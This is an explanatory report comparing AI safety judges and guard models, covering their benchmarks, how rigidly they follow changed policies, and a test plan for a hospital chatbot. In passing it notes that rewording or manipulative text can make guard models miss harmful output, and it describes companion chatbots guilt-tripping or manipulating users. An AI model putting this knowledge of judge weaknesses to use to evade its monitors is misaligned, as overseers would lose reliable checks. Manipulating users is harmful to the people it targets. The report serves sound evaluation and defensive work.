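A second judge can recheck what the first one flags. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a system used inside the company in which small, fast classifiers choose which content to send to a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs while the user is already reading the answer, so it adds no delay but may catch a harmful answer late.

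Suppose the second judge confirms 95% of the harmful outputs it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The table continues the example of a million outputs. In the last column, the developer has lowered the first judge's threshold, giving it a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 4%.

| | First judge alone | With a second judge | Second judge and lower first threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
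| Outputs the second judge reads | 0 | 10,890 | 40,920 |
| Harmful outputs flagged at the end | 900 | 855 | 912 |
| Harmless outputs flagged at the end | 9,990 | about 500 | 1,998 |
| Final precision | 8.3% | 63% | 31% |

The second judge removes most of the false alarms, but it can't catch the 100 harmful outputs that the first judge missed, and it misses 45 more. Lowering the first judge's threshold makes up for these misses. At the original threshold, the second judge checks only about 1% of the outputs, so one that costs 100 times as much per output would only roughly double the total cost.

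The 5% figure may be optimistic. The only harmless outputs that reach the second judge are those the first wrongly flagged, and these are probably harder to classify than average. If the second judge wrongly confirmed 30% of them, precision would be 22%. A second judge trained on the same labels as the first is especially likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Fixed categories: Llama Guard and WildGuard

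Guard models differ mainly in the verdicts they give and in when they receive the safety policy.

| System | Year | Size | Labelled cases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7B | 13,997 | Safe or unsafe, then the categories violated |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7B | 86,759 | Harmful request, harmful answer, refusal: yes or no for each |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6B, 4B or 8B | over 1.19 million | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories and refusal |
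| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20B or 120B | not published | A label under the safety policy supplied, with reasoning |

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. Inan and colleagues took requests from an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to provoke models into harmful behaviour, labelled every request and answer. The test set contained about a quarter of the 13,997 pairs. Some categories were very small. For example, the suicide and self-harm category had only 96 unsafe answers.

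The six categories are part of the input, and two changes to the training data taught the model to judge text only by the categories listed there. In some examples, the researchers deleted categories that the text didn't violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe".

The researchers measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect judge. On answers from its own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. On requests from OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856. Each judge did best on data labelled under its own safety policy, so the difference in policies probably explains much of Llama Guard's lead on its own test set. Adding OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples to the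 prompt raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's test set to 0.872. Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was entirely in English. The researchers also warn that text written to manipulate the judge could change its verdict.

WildGuard added the separate refusal verdict and trained on far more disguised requests. Its training set has 48,783 standalone requests and 37,976 requests paired with answers. On a test of answers to requests that only sound dangerous, or that closely resemble such requests, it scored an F1 of 94.7 for spotting harmful answers, against 91.3 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was better at spotting refusals, with an F1 of 98.1 against 92.8. When Rao and colleagues used WildGuard as a filter around a chatbot, the success rate of attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

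A newer guard model can perform worse than an older one. The Qwen Team tested guard models on seven English sets of answers, and WildGuard had an average F1 of 79.9, compared with 70.7 for the newer Llama Guard 3 and 67.5 for Llama Guard 4. These sets follow several safety policies, and one of them is WildGuard's own.

### A graded label: Qwen3Guard

Some outputs are acceptable on one service but not on another. The Qwen Team gave these a third label, "controversial". A developer can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

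Most of the training data had only two labels, so the team had to work out which cases were controversial:

1. It split the data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two models on A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one became stricter than the other.
3. Both models labelled B, and any case on which they disagreed became controversial.
4. It repeated the process with the halves swapped.

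The Qwen Team is inconsistent about which mix of training examples makes a model strict. It first says that doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, but later describes the model with extra safe examples as the strict one. The first claim is more plausible, but the method works either way because it only needs the two models to disagree. However, the cases it treats as controversial are those near the boundary between the two models, which may not be the cases people disagree about.

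The extra label helped most on requests. These are F1 scores for the 4B model:

| Test set of requests | Trained with two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

Strict mode scores better on Aegis and loose mode on the other two, so a score depends heavily on whose safety policy produced the labels. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B model on seven English sets of requests, using the better mode for each set. With either mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an earlier guard model, PolyGuard. The choice of mode hardly matters on answers, where strict mode alone averages 83.6, clearly above WildGuard's 79.9. The smallest version, with 0.6B parameters, averages 82.0 with the better mode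 for each set.

Another version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the main model writes it, so software can stop a harmful answer partway through. To find where each unsafe answer in the training data turned unsafe, the team cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it. The first unsafe token was the earliest one that met two conditions: at least 85% of the continuations after it were unsafe or controversial, and a large Qwen model judged the text so far to be unsafe. The trained judge flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In about 86% of test answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked. Its F1 scores averaged about two points lower than those of the version that reads whole answers.

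The developers warn that rewording or added context can make Qwen3Guard miss harmful text, and that it may flag some cultural or language groups too often. It also has no way to adapt to local laws and customs beyond its two modes.

### Reading the safety policy at the time of use: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI fine-tuned its open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, to read any safety policy a developer supplies, reason about the case and label it. If the hospital decides that its chatbot may discuss doses of ordinary painkillers, it can edit the rule without labelling new cases or retraining the model. How faithfully the verdicts follow such an edit needs to be tested separately.

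OpenAI published almost nothing about the training data. In OpenAI's internal test, the model received several safety policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy.

| Model | Cases right under every safety policy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal judge) | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
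| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 |

These scores understate how accurate the judges are on a single policy. A judge that was right 86% of the time under each of five unrelated policies would get all five right in only 47% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the scores can't be converted to single-policy accuracy. It is more useful to compare each judge with its starting model. Fine-tuning added 11.5 points at 20B, and using a model six times larger added only 2.7 more.

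The gains were smaller on public data. On ToxicChat, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 79.9, compared with 75.9 for its starting model and 81.0 for GPT-5.

OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks, and that the reasoning makes the model too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI also cautions that the written reasoning can include invented content or misstate the safety policy, so it isn't a reliable record of why the model gave its verdict.

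A judge that reads the safety policy is a good starting point when the rules are new or change often, because it needs no labels. A small guard model makes more sense once the rules are stable and the volume is high. The slower, policy-reading judge can help label the guard model's training data, but the guard model will then inherit some of its errors.

### A judge for AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend or partner over many conversations. It can harm its user in ways that general guard models were never trained to detect, such as making the user feel guilty for seeing friends. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained CompanionGuard, a judge specifically for AI companions. Its safety policy has 13 categories, including manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user's feelings.

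All the training conversations were synthetic. With the help of language models, the researchers wrote 1,300 scenarios, each with a user, a companion and a behaviour to provoke. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and pushed towards that behaviour, and ten different models played the companion for one, three, five or seven turns. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each dialogue and quoted the replies that broke the rules. On 390 dialogues, its verdicts agreed closely with people's (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

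To make an unsafe example, the researchers cut each unsafe dialogue off just after the companion's first bad reply. To make a safe one, they cut the same dialogue off one companion reply earlier, unless the companion's very first reply was bad. Training on full dialogues instead of these near-identical pairs raised the false-positive rate from 27.1% to 45.9%.

CompanionGuard is Llama Guard 3 8B fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 16 on 16,846 examples. Training made one pass through the data and took about half an hour on eight GPUs. The test set had 857 other examples, 528 of them unsafe. Every judge in the table received the companion safety policy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 13 categories and for "safe", so it also measures whether the judge identifies the right category of harm.

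| Judge | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CompanionGuard | 73.5 | 77.5 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4 | 73.5 | 51.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 59.6 | 58.5 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 51.8 | 43.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 46.7 | 26.4 | 20.2 |
| Flagging everything | 61.6 | 76.2 | – |

The fine-tuning clearly worked, since Llama Guard 3 was close to useless here without it. But CompanionGuard's accuracy lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is only 13 cases, which could be chance. Its real advantages over the general models are that it is better at naming the type of harm and costs less because it is an 8B model. The F1 scores are not very informative, because a judge that flagged every example would score 76.2. The researchers also did not test stronger general models such as Claude Opus 5, which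 they had used to write the target behaviours.

Starting from an existing guard model didn't always help. After fine-tuning on the same data, the general model Qwen3-8B reached 68.3% accuracy, while Qwen3Guard 8B reached 67.0%. Liao and colleagues chose Llama Guard 3 by comparing all three models on the test set, which probably inflates the final score slightly.

The test data are very similar to the training data. Both come from the same kinds of scenario, simulated user, companion models and safety policy, and Claude Sonnet 5 labeled both. The researchers split the data by group but don't explain what a group is, so it isn't clear whether dialogues from the same scenario could appear in both the training and test sets.

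The labels also have problems. Claude Sonnet 5 produced them, but its answers differed from 28% of the labels when it took the test as an ordinary judge. For labelling, it was given the whole dialogue and the behaviour to look for. It was also instructed to ignore every other kind of harm, so an example labelled "safe" for manipulation could still contain verbal abuse.

CompanionGuard's accuracy and false-positive rate imply a recall of 74% and a precision of 81% on this test. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, these rates would produce about 270,000 false alarms per million replies and catch 739 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because every safe example in the test is the opening of a dialogue that later went wrong. The test contains no ordinary, harmless conversations, so it doesn't measure how often CompanionGuard would interrupt one.

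Liao and colleagues also tested CompanionGuard on two collections of real companion conversations. On CompanionHarm, which has 1,391 dialogues and uses the same 13 categories, its F1 was 42.0, against 27.5 for Llama Guard 3 with the companion policy. Its accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as on the synthetic test, but only because most of these dialogues are safe. The two scores imply that it caught 32% of the unsafe dialogues and wrongly flagged 8% of the safe ones. On AICompanionBench, where 78% of the 2,123 dialogues are unsafe, it raised F1 from 30.4 to 59.3 but almost certainly missed more than half of the unsafe dialogues.

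## Testing a safety judge beyond its training data

CompanionGuard caught a much smaller share of the unsafe text in real conversations than in synthetic ones like those it was trained on. In everyday use, a safety judge also has to handle unfamiliar outputs, new slang and changes to the safety policy. A test drawn from the same source as the training data shows little about how well the judge will handle them.

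### Judges that became classifiers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examines four open models fine-tuned to judge the quality of chatbot answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to choose the better of two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The researchers ran each judge on the others' tests, with GPT-4 for comparison.

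| Judge | JudgeLM's test, accuracy (%) | PandaLM's test, accuracy (%) | Prometheus's test, correlation with reference scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 |

JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own test, and Prometheus beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test. The worst failures came when a judge had to give a kind of verdict it hadn't been trained to give. Prometheus's accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2% when the researchers had it score the two answers separately and then compared the scores.

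The judges did worse than GPT-4 on two tests closer to safety work. JudgeLM picked the safer of two answers 82.5% of the time, Auto-J 86.9% and PandaLM 57.0%, compared with 98.8% for GPT-4. On ToxicChat, Auto-J scored 87.4% and Prometheus 77.1%, compared with 94.5% for GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers, which sort inputs much as the training labels did but no longer follow general instructions. To support this, they trained three new models on each judge's data:

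1. A 7B chat model, Vicuna, learned to write its verdict as text.
2. The same model learned with a new output layer that could produce only a label or a score.
3. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT about 20 times smaller, learned to produce a label or a score.

The first model, which wrote its verdicts as text, had almost no advantage over the other two, which suggests that writing verdicts this way drew little on broader abilities. On JudgeLM's test, the three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. Their scores on Prometheus's test correlated with each other at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. DeBERTa fell clearly behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the examples were longer than the 512 tokens it could read.

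This experiment shows that a small classifier can do the trained task about as well as a large judge. It is weaker evidence that the large judge had lost its other abilities, because models trained on the same labels will tend to agree on similar test cases whatever else they can do. The judges' response to new instructions is better evidence. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old format when told to explain their reasoning before the verdict. But a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy at choosing the safer answer from 71.8% to 86.9%, so at least one judge still made some use of its instructions.

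None of the four was a guard model. Guard models usually receive a safety policy in the prompt, and Llama Guard's training included examples with categories removed, so they might be better at following a change in the rules.

### When the safety policy changes

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested this with 13 judges. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a 3B model called Tiny Aya. The other three had been fine-tuned for safety: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

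The researchers used three datasets. The first had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and the second had 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024. Both included chatbot answers to the requests. The third was a sample of 1,000 requests and answers from SORRY-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

In the first two datasets, people had recorded the topic of each text and how serious it was, as well as whether it was safe. The researchers could therefore rewrite the safety policy and work out the new correct labels without asking anyone to label the texts again. They made two changes to the original safety policy:

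- The first made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe.
- The second made any mention of the five listed topics unsafe, including neutral information. A request for self-harm support services would therefore count as unsafe.

They defined steerability as the share of verdicts that changed with the safety policy:

$$\text{steerability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i\mid s')\neq f(x_i\mid s)\big]$$

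Here $f(x_i\mid s)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x_i$ under safety policy $s$, and $s'$ is the changed policy. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed 5% of their verdicts on average when they should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy was up to 15 percentage points lower under the changed policy than under the original.

The judges also barely used the original safety policy. Removing it from the prompt changed their average accuracy by no more than 2 points. They had probably learned similar rules in training and were mostly applying those, so an ordinary accuracy test would have made it look as if they were following the policy in the prompt.

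### Calling the classes "1" and "2"

The researchers then removed every mention of safety from the prompt and asked the judges to sort the same texts into categories 1 and 2. Steerability more than doubled. The judges could evidently understand much of the changed safety policy, and the words "safe" and "unsafe" may have led them to fall back on what they had learned in training.

However, the new prompt also spelled out, topic by topic, which texts belonged in each category, and these clearer rules may have caused some of the improvement. The researchers found that most judges' accuracy stayed stable when they reworded the original prompt, but they didn't directly test whether the clearer rules helped.

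A judge can also change more of its verdicts without getting more of them right. The table shows the judges' average accuracy under the changed rules, with safe and unsafe cases weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Texts judged | First change, "safe"/"unsafe" | First change, "1"/"2" | Second change, "safe"/"unsafe" | Second change, "1"/"2" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multilingual requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
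| Multilingual requests with answers | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Requests with new terms | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Requests with new terms, with answers | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench answers | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

The numbered categories gave better results in eight of the ten comparisons. In one of the other two, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than chance. Renaming the labels is worth trying because it needs no training, but the developer has to check it against labelled cases. (The two changes were different for SORRY-Bench, which has its own topics.)

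### Explaining unfamiliar terms

A judge may also misjudge an output because a word in it is unfamiliar. Alloula and colleagues give the example of "alky", a made-up term for alcohol that could get past a keyword filter. They measured context-sensitivity, the share of verdicts that change when the prompt includes an explanation of such a term.

For the English requests with new slang and events, relevant explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations had little effect on accuracy. For the multilingual requests, relevant explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the regional terms.

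So an explanation can fill a gap in a judge's knowledge more easily than a new rule can override what the judge learned in training. The two properties also seem to be separate. Neither correlated significantly with the other or with accuracy, although 13 judges are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### What the safety-trained judges did differently

The 5% figure is an average for a group of mostly general models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes a judge rigid. The general models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

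For a control experiment on the safety-trained judges, the researchers wrote an absurd safety policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. The judges applied it to 240 chatbot answers about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects. Most judges were right more than 95% of the time, but Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did significantly worse.

The researchers then applied the same safety policy to the multilingual requests. None of these mentioned sport, so all of them should have counted as safe, including those that are harmful by ordinary standards. Nemotron, Tiny Aya and the Claude models each got more than 15% wrong. It may be sensible for a judge to flag real harms even when the policy allows them, but this is a problem when the developer has a good reason for an unusual rule.

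Nemotron also changed its verdicts more often than any other judge when the prompt contained extra information, whether relevant or not. A judge that readily changes its verdicts in response to added text can therefore still be bad at following a new safety policy.

The researchers don't list gpt-oss-safeguard among the judges that failed the sports tests. This may be because OpenAI trained it to apply whatever safety policy it is given, but one model isn't enough to establish this. It may have been at a disadvantage in other tests because it is designed to reason before answering, while the experiment required judges to answer within 512 tokens and without an explanation. General models newer than GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, may also be better at following a changed safety policy.

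### Fourteen guard models on one benchmark

A safety judge can also fail on new data when the rules stay the same. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open guard models, from 110M to 20B parameters, on 79,331 texts from four public datasets. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe texts. Two larger models, the 12B Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, missed 67% and 75% of them, respectively.

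These results depend heavily on how the benchmark defines "unsafe". About 85% of the texts, including all the safe ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings and their continuations. The labels came from an automatic toxicity score, with anything above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Swearing alone could make a text count as unsafe, although it isn't one of the 14 hazards Llama Guard 4 is meant to detect. The table shows what some of the guard models are designed to detect and the share of unsafe texts they caught in three of the datasets.

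| Guard model | What it looks for | RealToxicityPrompts (%) | HarmBench (%) | BeaverTails (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Ten categories of harm, with "controversial" counted as unsafe | 80.1 | 100.0 | 94.8 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 23 categories | 73.0 | 99.0 | 88.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13 categories | 66.6 | 100.0 | 93.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Four categories | 37.9 | 81.6 | 65.3 |
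| Llama Guard 4 12B | 14 categories | 22.0 | 92.2 | 63.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whatever its prompt specifies | 20.2 | 80.6 | 36.3 |
| PoliteGuard 110M | Impoliteness | 61.3 | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| MetaHateBERT 110M | Hate speech | 17.9 | 1.9 | 10.2 |

Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the requests in HarmBench, which were written to get harmful help from chatbots, but only 22% of the unsafe texts in RealToxicityPrompts. It may have applied its own safety policy reasonably well to texts that mostly broke a different policy. The mismatch is clearer for PoliteGuard, which detects rudeness, because the researchers counted "impolite" as "unsafe".

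Some labels also describe more text than the guard models were given. Each RealToxicityPrompts score averaged the toxicity of a text's opening and its continuation, but the guard models were tested on the opening alone. If an opening scored 0.3 and its continuation 0.8, the average would be 0.55 and the opening would be labeled unsafe, so a guard model that passed it would be counted as wrong. BeaverTails has a similar weakness, since its labels describe a question and its answer together.

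A different safety policy is a weaker explanation for gpt-oss-safeguard's misses, because the researchers gave it a policy written for the benchmark's own categories. It still missed 64% of the human-labelled BeaverTails cases. Some of those questions may have looked harmless without their answers, but the other guard models also judged them without answers, and most caught far more.

Harsh and colleagues rank the guard models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than false alarms. This favours Qwen3Guard, whose recall and accuracy imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe texts. Averaging recall with the share of safe texts passed puts Nemotron first with 73% and Qwen3Guard seventh with 69%. If "controversial" counts as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall falls from 83.97% to 46.75%, which would move it from first to tenth in the recall ranking.

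The benchmark therefore can't show which guard model is safest in general, but it is more useful for showing that a developer can't choose one by size. The correlation between size and recall was only 0.21 and could easily be due to chance, though the models also differed in their training data and purpose.

### What small classifiers can do

Three of the models in this comparison were small encoders like BERT, which classify text but don't generate it. The strongest, EthicalEye, has 270M parameters. It caught 92% of the profanity and 90% of the harassment, more than any of the larger guard models, but only 19% of the violence.

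This fits the earlier result with DeBERTa. A small classifier may be enough for one stable kind of harm if the developer has enough examples and most of the texts fit within its input limit. But it can't apply a new safety policy from a prompt, so the developer has to retrain it whenever the rules change.

### Guard models and general models on the same texts

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu compared four guard models with six general models on the same texts from six safety benchmarks. Each benchmark supplied about 200 texts, half of them harmful. The figures below for individual general models are rounded averages across the six benchmarks.

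| Judge | False alarms on harmless texts (%) | Missed harmful texts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many more harmful texts, while WildGuard and Aegis missed slightly fewer. ShieldGemma, whose safety policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed most of the harmful cases in BeaverTails, which covers 14. Even a guard model that applies its own safety policy correctly is unsuitable for a service that needs to catch harms outside that policy.

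WildGuard did about as well as Qwen2.5 32B, a general model more than four times its size. This is encouraging for small guard models, but WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each had trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

The average for the general models also understates how well they can perform. Llama 3.1 8B was especially sensitive to the layout of the question. On the XSTest benchmark, its false alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% when Hu swapped the letters for the two possible answers. All six general models date from early 2025 or before, and a current one might do much better, so a developer should include one when repeating the comparison.

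### Seven guard models in Chinese

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven guard models on Chinese conversations. They began with 538 questions and statements based on an internal safety policy, then altered them in 21 ways to make the risk harder to recognise. Four chatbots answered the original and altered versions, and the guard models judged the answers.

On the answers to altered queries, recall ranged from 23.1% for WildGuard to 63.5% for YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model that can also explain its verdicts. WildGuard had the fewest false alarms, flagging 3.1% of safe answers, while YuFeng-XGuard flagged 12.4%. PolyGuard flagged 68.9% of safe answers but caught only 43.5% of unsafe ones.

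These results are weaker than their accuracy suggests. Six of the guard models were right about 81% to 84% of the time, but only about 20% of the answers were unsafe, so a judge that passed everything would have scored about 80%. It is also hard to interpret the researchers' finding that the guard models disagreed with the reference labels more often after the queries were altered, because fewer than 4% of the answers to the original queries were unsafe. A judge could agree with nearly all of those original labels by calling every answer safe.

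Some of the missed answers may also reflect different safety policies. In one example, a chatbot accurately translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed warnings about it. The benchmark counts the translation as unsafe because it repeats a harmful message without correcting it. YuFeng-XGuard classified it as safe, which is reasonable under many safety policies. The guard models received their usual prompts, and the benchmark's detailed rules are private.

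The audit tested no general models as judges, but general models provided most of the reference labels. When three of them agreed, Yang and colleagues accepted their label and had experts check a random 20% of these cases. The experts checked larger shares of the cases where the models disagreed. The results therefore show that the guard models often disagreed with strong general models and experts, but not how well a general model would have done as a judge.

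Judges can also be sensitive to harmless changes in wording, and people who want a harmful output to pass will look for ways to exploit the judges' mistakes.

### Training on varied rules

If a judge becomes rigid because it learned one set of rules, training it on many sets might help. Prometheus, an early test of this idea, was trained on thousands of scoring criteria. In its own test, it scored answers as well on out-of-domain cases (a correlation of 0.87) as on familiar ones (0.86).

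Yet Prometheus could barely pick the better of two answers, and a prompt about toxicity made it no better at detecting toxicity than its usual prompt did. The varied criteria helped it with new cases of the same kind of task but didn't preserve its ability to follow other instructions. A developer who wants a flexible judge probably needs to vary the form of the task too, including the labels, the layout of the rules and whether the judge reads one output or two.

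The training data should also include the same output under different safety policies, with different correct verdicts. If every description of a drug's effects is labeled unsafe, the judge can learn to flag drug names without using the policy. It has to use the policy if half of the descriptions come with a pharmacy's policy that allows them and half with a children's game's policy that prohibits them.

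In OpenAI's internal test, gpt-oss-safeguard was much better than its starting model at applying several safety policies at once, which suggests that this kind of training can work. But the model's low recall in the comparison of 14 guard models is a reason to test it carefully before relying on it.

### Retrieving the safety policy

A developer can also have software retrieve only the parts of the safety policy that apply to each output. For an answer about painkillers, the judge might receive the hospital's rules on doses and on advice for pregnant patients. This keeps the prompt short even if the safety policy is a hundred pages long.

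Retrieval gives the judge the right rule, but the judge may still fail to apply it. The judges that changed only 5% of their verdicts already had the complete new safety policy in their input. Retrieval is more promising for explaining new slang or local events, where added information did improve the verdicts.

Software that looks up rules for the judge may also fetch the wrong rule or miss an exception. To find out whether the search or the judge is at fault, a developer can supply the correct rules by hand. If the verdicts get much better, the search needs work. Otherwise, the developer needs to train the judge further or replace it.

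### Passing on uncertain cases

A narrow judge can remain useful if another judge handles the cases unlike its training data. Huang and colleagues calculated each fine-tuned judge's confidence by comparing the probabilities that it and the model it was built from assigned to the judge's output. They then sent GPT-4 the half of the cases in which the judge was less confident. On the test of choosing the safer answer, this raised accuracy from JudgeLM's 82.8% to 96.4%, close to the 98.8% GPT-4 scored when it judged every case.

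The benefit of sending uncertain cases to a person depends on whether the judge is less confident when it's wrong. In Hu's comparison, sending the least confident half of the cases to a person would have cut the error rate on the rest from 20.5% to 8.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2 7B. If a judge confidently applies an old rule, it won't send a person the cases that a new rule has changed.

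### A test plan for a new judge

A hospital has fine-tuned a guard model for its patient chatbot and wants to know whether it can rely on the model. These tests check for the failures found in the studies above.

1. **Label cases under the hospital's own safety policy.** Public datasets are useful for finding weak spots, but their labels may follow different rules. At least two people should label each case, and the hospital should keep a record of the cases on which they disagree.

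2. **Compare several judges on the same cases.** Include the new guard model, the model it was trained from and a current general model with a good prompt. Work out the scores for flagging everything and for passing everything too, since a judge that barely beats either is of little use.

3. **Use outputs from new sources.** Test answers from another chatbot, from later months and in every language that patients use. Report recall separately for each kind of harm, because a good average can hide a category that the judge almost always misses. Measure false alarms on ordinary conversations.

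4. **Change one rule.** Suppose the hospital decides to allow advice on normal doses of common painkillers. Collect 200 cases whose correct label changes and 800 whose label stays the same, using only cases that the judge labelled correctly under the old rule. Then measure two rates:

$$\text{correct changes}=\frac{\text{verdicts changed among the 200}}{200}\qquad \text{unwanted changes}=\frac{\text{verdicts changed among the 800}}{800}$$

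If one judge changes 120 of the 200 verdicts and 8 of the 800, its rates are 60% and 1%. If another changes 60 of the 200 and 68 of the 800, its rates are 30% and 8.5%. Both change 128 verdicts, so they have the same steerability, but the first follows the new rule much better. With 200 cases, the margin of error on the 60% is about 7 points.

5. **Remove the safety policy.** If the verdicts stay almost the same, the judge is mostly applying rules it learned in training. That may be acceptable while those rules match the hospital's, but it's a warning that later edits may have little effect. A harmless invented rule, such as one against mentioning ball sports, shows whether the judge can follow unfamiliar instructions at all.

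6. **Explain new terms.** Test outputs with recent slang or new drug names in three ways: without an explanation, with the correct one and with an irrelevant one. The correct explanation should improve the verdicts, and the irrelevant one should leave them unchanged.

7. **Vary the format.** Try numbered categories in place of "safe" and "unsafe", and swap the order of the labels. If the results differ a lot, choose the format on one set of cases and measure it on another.

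8. **Check what happens to uncertain cases.** Measure the error rate after passing on the least confident 5%, 10% and 20% to a second judge or a member of staff. Decide in advance how to treat a verdict such as "controversial" and an output that the software can't read. In the Chinese audit, one guard model produced 625 verdicts that the researchers couldn't use, and leaving such cases out makes a judge look more reliable than it is.

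The hospital should set the pass marks before it sees the results. It might require 95% recall on dangerous advice about medicines and accept less on rude language. If the guard model passes the tests on new sources but fails the test with changed rules, the hospital can still use it, as long as it retrains and retests the model whenever the rules change. If the guard model also fails on new sources, the general model is the safer choice for any category where it passes, and staff should review the other categories.

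## Where the comparison with specialised scientific models holds and where it fails

The success of specialised scientific models is one reason to expect narrow safety judges to work. The argument by analogy is:

1. Further training can make a general model an expert in a science.
2. Judging whether an output is safe is also a field of expertise.
3. So further training can make a general model an expert judge of safety.

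The first premise is true within limits. AstroSage gained about 6 points on astronomy questions, while many specialised medical models showed no measurable gain. The second premise is weaker, because "expertise" can mean knowing facts or making good decisions, and the training that worked in astronomy mainly taught facts.

The conclusion that a general language model can be fine-tuned into a safety judge has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that a judge can apply a fixed safety policy fairly well to familiar kinds of text. Guard models already do this, so that version is true whether or not the analogy with scientific models holds. The analogy matters more for the ambitious version, in which a judge is reliable enough on new cases to work without supervision.

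### Two kinds of scientific model

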